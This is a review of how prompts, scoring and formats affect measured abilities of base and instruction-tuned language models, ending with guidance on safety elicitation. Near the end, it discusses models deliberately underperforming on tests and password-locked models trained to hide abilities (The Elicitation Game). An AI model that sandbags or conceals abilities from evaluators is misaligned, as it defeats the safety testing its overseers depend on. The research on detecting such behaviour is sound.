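Wang and colleagues did the same with an instruction. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training data, then compared two versions of the prompt's first line. This time they supplied no opening. These are the MATH-500 scores, in percent.

| First line of the prompt | Original data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step. | 12.2 | 14.9 |
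| Think duck duck goose. | 6.4 | 16.5 |

The edit made "duck duck goose" more common in texts that work through problems. Afterward, the nonsense phrase worked about as well as the real one, on this test and on others. The Bayesian account predicts this improvement, which is the most direct evidence so far that a base model can respond to an instruction through an association learned in training.

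The edited phrase appeared wherever "step by step" used to, so the model could learn to treat it as a synonym, as a person who had read only the edited texts probably would. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an instruction's meaning is irrelevant. Putting an irrelevant sentence before a question is a different test, because the model has never seen that sentence used for that purpose. The real phrase also kept working after the edit, so the model had learned its use from earlier pretraining or from related wording.

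The experiment also lacks two controls. It has no run with the first line deleted, so we can't tell how much either phrase helps compared with no phrase at all. It also doesn't test a third phrase that the edit left alone. Scores rose by 10.1 points with the nonsense phrase and by 2.7 points with the real one, and some of that 7.4-point difference could come from the edited model being less easily distracted by an odd first line. With scores this low, the test would be worth repeating after full mid-training.

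### A model with no working opening

Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 0.5% on MATH-500 with the step-by-step prompt, and the best opening they tested raised this only to 2.0%. It scored 18.7% with four worked examples, and all three openings they tried lowered that score. They suggest that Llama's training data may contain less reasoning text with a consistent opening, but those data are not public.

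Llama can do more of the math than its low scores suggest. With the step-by-step prompt, 94% of its responses contained no answer that the grading code could find. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) measured 32.3% for the same base model on the same 500 problems. The prompt there was "Answer the following question:", then the question after "Q:" and an empty "A:". That study also used a language model as the grader and had Llama always pick the likeliest token, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, a score of 32% under one setup and 0.5% under another shows that the second setup misses some of Llama's ability.

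Openings had little effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the opposite reason. It already scored 63.3% with the step-by-step prompt, and the best opening added 3 points. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 models readily answer bare questions.

### Steering the model from inside

Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model by changing its internal state instead of its input text. They kept the prompt minimal so that any reasoning would come from the steering, but the prompt still included "Answer the following question:", which is a generic instruction.

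The researchers paired each base model with a reasoning model, a version of the same model with further training. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as listing the given data or doing a calculation. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of step when added to its internal state. They then ran the two models together on new problems. When both predicted the same next token, the base model wrote it. When their predictions differed, the reasoning model's internal state determined the category, and the matching vector steered the base model's choice.

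They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{steered}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{reasoning}}-s_{\text{base}}}.$$

For the four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, average recovery was about 76%, with steering at only 5% to 12% of the tokens. Steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. On harder problems, recovery was only 49% to 60% for the larger model pairs, those with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

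Recovery was only 11% for the models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. That figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning; the other four average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues think imitation teaches new kinds of reasoning steps, whereas reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use steps the base model can already perform. They acknowledge that their vectors may have been worse at capturing what the imitating models learned.

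Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the models perform worse than with no steering, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. But the steered model relied heavily on the reasoning model. The vectors were trained on the reasoning model's solutions, and the reasoning model was also run on every new problem to find where the base model's next token differed from its own. Steering at random positions instead reduced recovery from about 77% to 28% for the larger of two models and to below zero for the smaller. Choosing when to use a step is part of being able to reason, and here that choice depended on the reasoning model. Wang and colleagues' openings are better evidence that the base model can reason by itself, since it received two tokens and wrote everything after them.

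## Do base models look weaker than they are beside instruction-tuned ones?

When a base model and its instruction-tuned version get the same prompt, the difference in their scores partly reflects how familiar each is with that kind of request, because tuning trained only one of them on it. Researchers often treat the difference as the effect of tuning on ability alone. When Davidson and colleagues changed only the prompt, the tuned version of Llama-2-7B trailed the base version on bare questions, led it by a wide margin with instructions, and led it by much less with ten demonstrations.

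These results suggest that an ordinary request makes a base model look weaker than it is. A badly matched comparison can also make one look stronger than it is, and a comparison from January 2026 probably does.

### Base models ahead on grade-school math

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model made 20 attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved with step-by-step reasoning.

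| Model | No examples: base | No examples: tuned | Eight examples: base | Eight examples: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50 | 72.02 | 93.25 | 90.07 |
| Llama-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
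| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Without examples, the tuned Llama3-70B scored 32.67 points below its base version. With eight examples, the gap shrank to 3.86 points, and the base model led in four of the eight base-tuned pairs, while the tuned model led in the other four. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than reasoning.

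But the low scores can't reflect what the tuned models can do. Without examples, the tuned Kimi-K2, the largest model in the test, solved fewer of these grade-school problems than the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest. On the much harder MATH-500 problems, the same Kimi-K2 solved about 94%. Something in the setup must have lowered the large tuned models' scores by about 30 points.

The answer format may partly explain the results. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, and a program tried to repair any broken output. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out the first final answer. So a tuned model was more likely to be marked wrong for a right answer in the wrong format. But this can't easily explain why the tuned Kimi-K2 did so well on MATH-500.

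### Twenty attempts are not always twenty chances

The two kinds of model also produced their 20 attempts differently. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts a separate response from each of the 20 most likely first tokens. A good opening alone can greatly raise a base model's score.

The tuned models used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature $T$ changes the probability of each token $w$ to

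$$p_T(w)\propto p(w)^{1/T},$$

so a temperature of 0.05 raises every probability to the 20th power. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model now picks the first about 3,300 times as often as the second, instead of 1.5 times. Most of a tuned model's 20 attempts were probably close copies of one another.

This matters a great deal when one success is enough. A model that is right on each attempt with probability $p$, independently of the others, solves a question with probability

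$$1-(1-p)^{20}.$$

If a question counts as solved when at least one of 20 sampled answers is right, a model with a 10% chance of being right on each sample ($p=0.1$) scores 88%. A model that gives the same answer all 20 times and is right on 70% of the questions scores 70%. The first model would look better, although 90% of its answers are wrong. Running both versions of Llama3-70B with the same method would show how much of the 32.67 points came from sampling.

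### A different grader and some repeated numbers

On MATH-500, Munjal and colleagues graded the same responses with two programs. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points with the first program but by only 0.8 with the second. For Qwen3-8B, the base version's 12.4-point lead disappeared with the second program. Both programs rejected a plain "C" when the answer key had the letter in parentheses, and the second also failed to recognize two ways of typesetting one quarter as the same number. By the second program's scores, the tuned version led in five of the eight pairs and no base version led by more than 0.8 points, so the GSM8K pattern doesn't carry over to these harder problems.

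The third test, MedCalc, covers medical calculations such as a dosage or a risk score, and its results were mixed. When given no examples but told to think step by step, the base Kimi-K2 beat its tuned version, 76.22% to 70.11%, while the tuned Qwen3-8B beat its base version, 56.83% to 52.05%. Without the instruction to think step by step, the tuned Kimi-K2 solved only 38.01%.

Some of the MedCalc numbers look wrong. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B have scores identical to two decimal places in six of the seven question categories, and differ by less than a point in the seventh. Both average about 62%, well above the base Llama3-70B's 51.67%. With one example in the prompt, both drop to about 45%, while every other base model improves.

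The Qwen3-8B result has a similar problem. In every category, the base model's scores without examples match the base Qwen3-0.6B's scores with one example. If those scores belong to the smaller model, the paper has no valid base score to support the tuned Qwen3-8B's lead without examples. With one example, the base Qwen3-8B outscored the tuned version, 72.40% to 67.81%. We know of no corrected version of the paper.

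The comparisons between base and tuned models are therefore weak evidence about which is better at reasoning. There is stronger evidence that tuned models are sensitive to the prompt, because it comes from comparing each tuned model with itself. Eight examples in the prompt raised the tuned Kimi-K2's score on GSM8K by 28 points, and asking it to think step by step raised its score on MedCalc by 32 points.

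### Other comparisons

Separate evidence suggests that instruction tuning makes models better at following instructions but somewhat worse at using examples. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (Irsoy et al., 2025) tested models partway between a base model and its tuned version. In several model families, weakening the tuning raised scores on classic language tasks with examples in the prompt but lowered scores on AlpacaEval, which tests responses to general requests.

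Other tests favor the tuned models. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark on real-world statistical distributions, the tuned version did at least as well overall as the base version in every model family. On several tasks, tuning raised the score from zero. A zero could mean that the base model lacked the knowledge or that it never gave an answer the scorer could use, so these tasks provide little evidence about ability. An and colleagues' InFoBench results show more clearly that base models have trouble with detailed requests. Ordinary tuning more than doubled the share of requirements that Llama-3.1-8B met.

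### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

Researchers can ask whether base and instruction-tuned models succeed at the same tasks, rather than which kind is better. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned 90 models from Llama-2 and Mistral base models. They prompted the tuned models with instructions and the base models with solved examples, which is closer to giving each a prompt it can use. These are some of the accuracies for Llama-2-13B, in percent.

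| Task | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

The base model clearly looked weaker than it is on SocialIQA. It scored near chance without examples, but with examples it slightly outscored the tuned model. On the object-tracking task, neither examples nor tuning helped.

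Across 21 tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the base models given examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what tuned models can do, just as it limits base models. They measured the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $d_i$ is the difference between task $i$'s rank for one model and its rank for the other. It is 1 if both models rank the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

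For Llama-2-13B's average scores, $\rho$ is about 0.68. But the tuned model's scores also correlate, at about 0.46, with those of the base model *without* examples, which mostly guessed or failed. Some of the correlation must therefore come from the tests themselves, because guessing on a two-choice question scores 50%, while even good translations get low BLEU scores.

A correlation also can't show that base scores set a ceiling on tuned scores, because it compares the order of the scores and not their level. If tuning added 20 points to every task, $\rho$ would be exactly 1, but the tuned model would still have passed any limit the base scores suggested. On SNLI, the score rose from 37% to 81%, probably because SNLI was in the tuning data. QNLI wasn't, but related tasks were, and the tuned model scored 10 points higher than the base model did with examples.

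The evidence that a base model's abilities limit what its tuned version can do is strongest on the tasks least like the tuning data, such as object tracking. On those tasks, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that tuned models solved only what base models could solve when given examples in the prompt. However, each model was trained only once on 20,000 tuning examples, which is too little to show what more training could do.

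Changing the pretraining would be a more direct test. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) did this by comparing models with different pretraining data before and after tuning, and found that pretraining choices had lasting effects. But the models had at most 1 billion parameters, and all were tuned on the same dataset.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, that post-training can never elicit an ability the model didn't acquire in pretraining. Its evidence is that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to match the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview. With so few examples, most of that ability very likely came from pretraining, but this doesn't rule out that much more post-training could create a new ability. The claim is also true almost by definition, because to "elicit" an ability is to bring out one that already exists.

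### Should safety testers use base models?

If tuning can hide an ability, a safety test of the released model might miss it. The LessWrong post *run evals on base models too* raised this worry about Google DeepMind, which was testing only post-trained models for dangerous abilities. The post compares the problem to a chess program trained to play competitively but punished for winning. The program's measured rating would be low, but it would still need most of its chess knowledge to make its losses believable.

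One commenter replied that developers want their models to be good at software and at working independently, so post-training should improve those abilities, not hide them. The commenter agreed that a tuned model might refuse to help with bioweapons or cybercrime, or might not try hard, but a small amount of fine-tuning would probably fix that. A better precaution would be to test a "helpful-only" model, one trained to do every task as well as possible with no safety restrictions.

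The post's author accepted that a helpful-only model would score higher than the base model, possibly much higher. So the two sides agree that testing only the released model is risky, but they still disagree about whether a base model would reveal anything that a helpful-only model wouldn't. Another commenter thought it might, for abilities that appear in pretraining mostly as plain text. Chess games, for example, usually appear as lists of moves, so a model may play best when it continues such a list.

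The main evidence against relying on base models came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same simple agent program, which let them run commands on a computer. The base model completed about 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed about 30%. The base model's prompt demonstrated how to act as an agent, and one commenter recalled perhaps ten examples. But METR had spent only a day or two improving that prompt, so some of the gap is probably due to a prompt that didn't bring out the base model's full ability.

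### Base models as software agents

In October 2025, Qin, Xi and colleagues considered it infeasible to test base models on complete agent tasks, so in *APTBench* they turned successful agent runs into multiple-choice and completion questions, such as which command should come next. A year later, some of the same researchers tested base models on complete tasks in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

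The method presents the work as a document for the base model to continue. The model writes its reasoning under a heading and a command between tags. A program runs the command and adds the result to the document, and the model continues from there. The document starts with the first three steps of a tuned model's attempt at the same task, which show how the process works but don't include the solution. If the model repeats itself or submits before changing any code, it gets one hint.

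The table compares two base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per attempt | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
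| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Left the code unchanged | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models could do a substantial share of the work, but they were much less likely to recover from a failed test or to finish. More attempts helped but didn't always close the gap. The base MiMo-V2.5 solved 59.4% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, still well below the post-trained version's average on a single attempt.

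Unlike the base models, the post-trained models used the original agent program and received no opening steps. On a sample of 100 problems, removing the three opening steps lowered the base Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate from 33% to 24% and the base MiMo-V2.5's from 42% to 28%. The format mattered even more. The base Qwen3.5-35B solved only 4.3% when the whole document had to be in JSON, so a test that used only JSON would have made it look almost useless as an agent.

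Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples. The two strongest gained only about 3 points, while Qwen3-30B rose from 7.4% to 19.6% and Gemma4-26B from 7.1% to 18.7%. It is unclear from these scores whether the document method had understated the weaker models more or those models had more to learn from the examples.

Today's base models may also have been trained on this kind of work during pretraining. The researchers tracked a model of their own through a stage that added question-answer and instruction data, and the share of its tool commands that were valid rose from 80% to 97%. Yet it solved only 10% of the problems at the end of that stage. It solved 27% after the next stage, which added records of agents at work and trained the model on longer texts. The instruction data had mostly taught the model to use the tools, and it needed further training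 to fix the software.

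## How should a test without instructions be designed and read?

The base Qwen3.5-35B solved about a third of the software problems when it could write its work as an ordinary document, but only 4% when the whole document had to be in JSON. The higher score shows that the model can solve at least that many of the problems, and the gap shows how strongly the format affects this model. Neither score sets an upper limit on what the model could do with a better prompt.

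The same logic applies to a test with and without instructions. Let $E$ be all the methods of prompting or lightly training a model that a tester could try within some budget, and let $s(e)$ be the model's true success rate with method $e$. Its ability, as far as that budget can reveal it, is the best of these rates:

$$A_E=\max_{e\in E}s(e).$$

Since $s(e)\le A_E$ for every method, a score with one prompt is a lower bound on ability. The difference between two prompts' scores, $s(e_1)-s(e_2)$, measures only how changing the prompt affects that model on those items. If a model scores 20% both with and without an instruction, the instruction made no difference to the score, but six examples might still raise it to 80%.

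The lower bound also assumes that right answers come from the ability in question. Leaked test items or a careless grader can raise a score, and so can guessing. If a model knows a fraction $a$ of the answers and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest, it scores

$$s=a+\frac{1-a}{k}$$

on average. On questions with four options, a score of 40% then corresponds to knowing just 20% of the answers.

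### Changing one thing at a time

If a task instruction beats the null-instruction baseline, the cause could be the extra text, the hint that there is a task, the name of the task or the list of allowed answers. A tester can separate most of these causes with a series of prompts. Here is one for the film reviews.

| Condition | What the model gets | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
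| Bare input | The review alone | | |
| Template only (the null-instruction baseline) | The review between "Review:" and "Sentiment:" | Bare input | The template's hints |
| Irrelevant text | A sentence about a ferry, then the template | Template only | Extra text of any kind |
| Generic instruction | "Complete the following task:", then the template | Irrelevant text | The hint that there is a task |
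| Task instruction | "Is this review positive or negative?", then the template | Generic instruction, irrelevant text | The name of the task and its answers |
| Random-label examples | Six reviews with random labels, then the template | Template only | The look of the task and the possible answers |
| Correct-label examples | The same six reviews with the right labels | Random-label examples | The link between reviews and labels |
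| Light fine-tuning | The template only, after brief training on other labeled reviews | Correct-label examples | What training adds to examples |

The model, test items, scoring method and length limit have to be the same with and without instructions. The start of the response also has to be the same, since supplying its first two tokens nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500.

The irrelevant text needs the most care, because it has sometimes worked as well as real instructions. It should have the same length, position and punctuation as the instruction it replaces. A fair control for "Is this review positive or negative?" is another question, such as "Does the ferry leave early or late?" The generic instruction is shorter, so it needs its own control. Using several irrelevant sentences is also safer, in case one happens to help or hurt.

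The task instruction in the table both names the task and lists the answers. Separately testing "Judge the sentiment of this review", which only names the task, and "Answer positive or negative", which mostly lists the answers, would show which part matters.

Random labels can be right by chance. If a coin flip decides each of six labels, at least five will be right about 11% of the time. The tester should therefore average over many draws or make exactly half the labels wrong.

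The test should also include a run with both the examples and the task instruction. In *InstructEval*, hand-written instructions usually helped when there were no examples and added little when there were six, so a single figure for the instruction's effect would have been misleading.

### What the patterns suggest

Each pattern of results has a natural reading, but also at least one rival.

| Result | Likely reading | Rival explanation | A test to separate them |
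|---|---|---|---|
| The task instruction scores far above the template, irrelevant text and generic instruction | The task was ambiguous | The instruction listed the answers or changed how the model worked | Name the task without listing the answers |
| The model ranks fixed answers well but scores badly in free text | Format failure | The model can recognize an answer but not produce one | Read the replies and regrade them leniently |
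| The bare input beats every template | Training included many such inputs followed by answers | The model memorized the items, or the templates were bad | Use items newer than the model and more templates |
| Irrelevant text does as well as the task instruction, and both beat the template | Extra text or punctuation helped | The test was too small to detect a difference | Use more items and more irrelevant sentences |
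| Every prompt scores near chance, but the fine-tuned model does well | The prompts failed to bring out an ability | Fine-tuning taught the ability | Give an early version of the model the same training |
| Everything scores near chance | The ability is missing | The methods were too weak, or the answer key is wrong | Use the same methods on a model known to have the ability |

The fine-tuning result is probably the hardest to interpret, because a few hundred examples can teach a model both the answer format and something about the task. Training a second copy on the same examples with shuffled labels helps separate the two, since that copy learns only the format. Fine-tuning a checkpoint saved partway through pretraining provides another check. If it gains as much as the finished model, the examples probably taught the skill.

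A score far below chance should be read differently from one near chance, because it shows that the model can tell the classes apart. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) compared 550 hand-written prompts and also tested each task without an instruction. Its sentiment tests required a "yes" or "no" answer, so guessing would score 50%. Without an instruction, the instruction-tuned model OPT-IML-1.3B scored 12.8% on short excerpts from film reviews. Reversing all its answers would have given 87.2%, so the model was clearly separating good reviews from bad ones. With no question in the prompt, nothing established that "yes" meant "positive". On a second set of film reviews, the same model scored 93.0% without an instruction.

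Results from the base model LLaMA-30B show why one dataset isn't enough. On the short excerpts, it scored 83.2% without an instruction, and its averages for different types of instruction ranged from 75.5% to 86.0%. On the second dataset, it scored 72.8% without an instruction, at least 14 points below its average for every type of instruction. A tester who used only the short excerpts would have concluded that instructions don't help this model judge film reviews.

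### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose that 20 instructions are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester tries each one on 200 items. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx0.035,$$

or about 3.5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best instruction will look about 6.6 points better than it is. If the tester runs just one prompt without an instruction, the comparison will show a 6.6-point benefit that doesn't exist.

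The inflation is smaller in practice because all the prompts share the same items, so an unusually easy set raises every score. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 4.7 points, still larger than many of the differences between instructions.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another, so that luck on the first set can't inflate the reported score. In METR's (2024) procedure for testing dangerous abilities, evaluators likewise improve their methods on development tasks and then score the model on test tasks. Davidson and colleagues also chose their instructions on separate questions.

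Even when the instruction is chosen on separate items, the comparison with a single null prompt is uneven, because a search through 200 instructions will find some that are truly better than average. To measure what the instruction itself contributes, the tester should also search through an equal number of templates without instructions. To measure what an ordinary request achieves, averaging over all the instructions is better than searching for the best one. The best prompt is the right choice only for measuring how much the model can do.

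Making many comparisons creates a similar problem. The eight conditions above form 28 pairs. If none of the changes had an effect, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 1.4 "significant" differences on average. Choosing a few important comparisons in advance reduces this risk. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations before running them.

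### Comparing item by item

Comparing two prompts item by item on the same items gives more information than comparing only their scores. In an invented example with 200 items, the model gets 90 right with both prompts, 76 wrong with both, 24 right only with the instruction, and 10 right only without it. It scores 57% with the instruction and 50% without it.

If the tester treats these as unrelated scores, the standard error of the difference is about 5.0 points, and a 7-point gain could easily be luck. But the 166 items with the same result under both prompts contribute nothing to the gain. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the first prompt gets right, $c$ the number that only the second gets right, and $n$ the total. The standard error is then

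$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which comes to 2.9 points here. The gain is 2.4 standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses the same two counts.

The counts also show how many results the instruction changed, which the average does not. If the instruction had fixed 60 items and broken 46, the gain would again be 7 points, but the result would have changed on more than half the items. Such changes in both directions are common. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that on average 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, meaning that a wording helps on some examples and hurts on others. On some tasks the share was above 70%. The thesis is about making models more robust through instruction tuning, so these figures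 may differ for base models.

### Punctuation and spacing

A tester who finds that an instruction adds four points should check how much the score changes when only the formatting changes. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after "Passage" without changing the content of the instruction or examples. They tried ten formats for each of 53 tasks, on base and instruction-tuned models. The median difference between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and on LLaMA-2-13B the difference reached 76 points.

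Chance explains part of the median difference between formats, but it can't explain the largest differences. Even on 1,000 items, ten equally good formats with an accuracy of 50% and independent errors would show a gap of about 4.9 points between the best and worst scores. Neither more examples nor larger models removed the problem.

The best format for one model was often not the best for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Comparing two models in a single fixed format can therefore favor one of them.

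Later work has found the same sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh's review cites two studies from 2024. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instruction could change which model ranked higher. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. In Sadrieh's own tests, which included the more recent Qwen3-8B, a single template was rarely the best or worst on every example.

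A test of instructions should run every condition in several formats. For each format, the tester can subtract the score without the instruction from the score with it, then report the average difference and the range across formats. If the instruction raises the score by six points in one format and lowers it by five in another, the average gain of half a point would describe its effect poorly.

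### Choosing how to score

Scoring can affect results even more than wording. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard for testing base models on multiple-choice questions because published scores were hard to compare. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama-3-8B scored 60.2% on one public leaderboard, a gap of 0.8 points. In Meta's own documentation, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points.

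The main cause was the layout. The leaderboard had the models score the full text of each answer, while Meta listed the answers under letters and had the models score the letters. Neither layout works for every model. Llama-3-70B scored 69.0% with the full text and 93.7% with letters, but the eight weakest of the 15 base models scored near chance with letters and above chance with the full text.

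A single model can also move from one group to the other during training. On MMLU, a version of OLMo-7B scored at chance when answering by letter until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although it already scored above chance when tested on the full text of the answers. The lettered test alone would have made it look as if the model had suddenly gained knowledge, when it had mostly learned how lettered questions work.

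OLMES therefore uses both layouts and keeps the better score. It also fixes five balanced examples for each test, the exact wording of the template and the correction for answer length. With these settings, using the best correction for each model instead of the fixed one would have raised the average score across models by at most 1.1 points on any test.

Keeping the better score makes sense for comparing models, but a test of instructions should report the scores for both layouts. An instruction that explains the letters might help a weak model in the lettered layout and do nothing in the full-text layout. A tester who kept only the higher score, here the full-text one, would miss that effect.

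OLMES includes some instructions, so it is not a no-instruction test. Gu and colleagues write that they add no instructions beyond the original one for MMLU, partly to remove a source of variation. But their lettered prompts for two other tests contain the lines "Choose the best continuation:" and "Fill in the blank:", which are effectively instructions. Removing these lines would probably change little, because every prompt has five examples.

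Tests with free-text answers should also report the share of replies that the grader could read. If the grader counts unreadable replies as wrong, a model that gives readable answers 40% of the time and gets 75% of those right scores only 30%. Such a model probably needs a better prompt, but the 75% isn't a reliable estimate of its ability, because it may have given readable answers mainly to the easy questions. Regrading a sample by hand is a useful check, since changing the grading program removed most of a 10.8-point gap in Munjal and colleagues' comparison.

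### How much failure proves

Showing that a model can't do something is much harder than showing that it can, which takes only one good method. If a model fails all 200 items in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1.5%, because a model with that rate would fail all 200 only about 5% of the time ($0.985^{200}\approx0.05$). But this limit applies only to that prompt and that kind of item. With another prompt, the rate could be much higher.

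This matters most for dangerous abilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual approach in AI developers' safety plans. The developer identifies abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, then designs tasks that require them and tries to get the model to do these tasks. If the model does them, the developer stops development or deployment until there are adequate precautions. The approach relies on the early ability appearing far enough ahead of the dangerous one, in time and computing power, for evaluators to notice it. Poor elicitation reduces that margin, because the model will have had the early ability for a while before any test detects it.

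### What evaluators ask for

The most detailed public guidelines come from METR (2024), which recommended that before testing a model, evaluators give it at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and run it with the best available supporting software. By that standard, prompting a base model is not enough to show that it lacks an ability.

Evaluators then sort the remaining failures into three groups:

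- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. They include refusals, software bugs and trouble with simple formatting.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of tokens.

Evaluators should correct every spurious failure, even during the final test, or count the run as a success. They may use only the development tasks to work on real failures. At the end, they state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

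Many of the base-model failures in earlier sections, including answers in the wrong format and replies that never stop, would count as spurious under METR's rules. But counting them as successes would distort a comparison of prompts, because the wrong format may be what the instruction prevents. It would also credit the model with answers it might have gotten wrong. The rules suit a safety test, where underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

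The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist its researchers follow in their own tests. They set a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. They also fix glaring failures, try all the prompting techniques that could help, and report both negative and positive results. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

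### What developers and the EU require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) calls for tests that approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. The tests should use the most capable settings, the best available software around the model and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning, because attackers could do that too. The framework still treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

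Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is less specific. It requires regular Risk Reports with capability test results, but its rules for those reports don't prescribe an elicitation method. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in advance, in great detail, which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Outside reviewers, when the policy calls for them, should know how such tests can mislead.

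The EU has the most explicit standard of the three. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commits companies to elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must minimize the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, for example if it deliberately does badly on tests. Their methods must be at least as good as those of people likely to misuse the model, and must also match how the company expects customers to use it. Test teams should get the version with the fewest safety restrictions, enough computing power and enough time, such as 20 business days. Companies can comply with the law in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

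The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers against the EU standard, and their public reporting was uneven. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described elicitation methods, such as tools, repeated attempts and improved prompts. For some of these methods, OpenAI didn't specify in its GPT-5 report which tests used them. The paper's table lists no methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have used some, but unless they report them, outsiders can't judge how much a low score means.

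### Testing the methods on a hidden ability

Evaluators rarely know a model's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it their methods have missed. One solution is to build a model whose ability they know. *The Elicitation Game* used models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the researchers can check how close each method gets without it.

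Prompting brought out the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the models that the researchers had made hardest to unlock. So a method that succeeds on multiple-choice questions may miss an ability that requires a longer answer.

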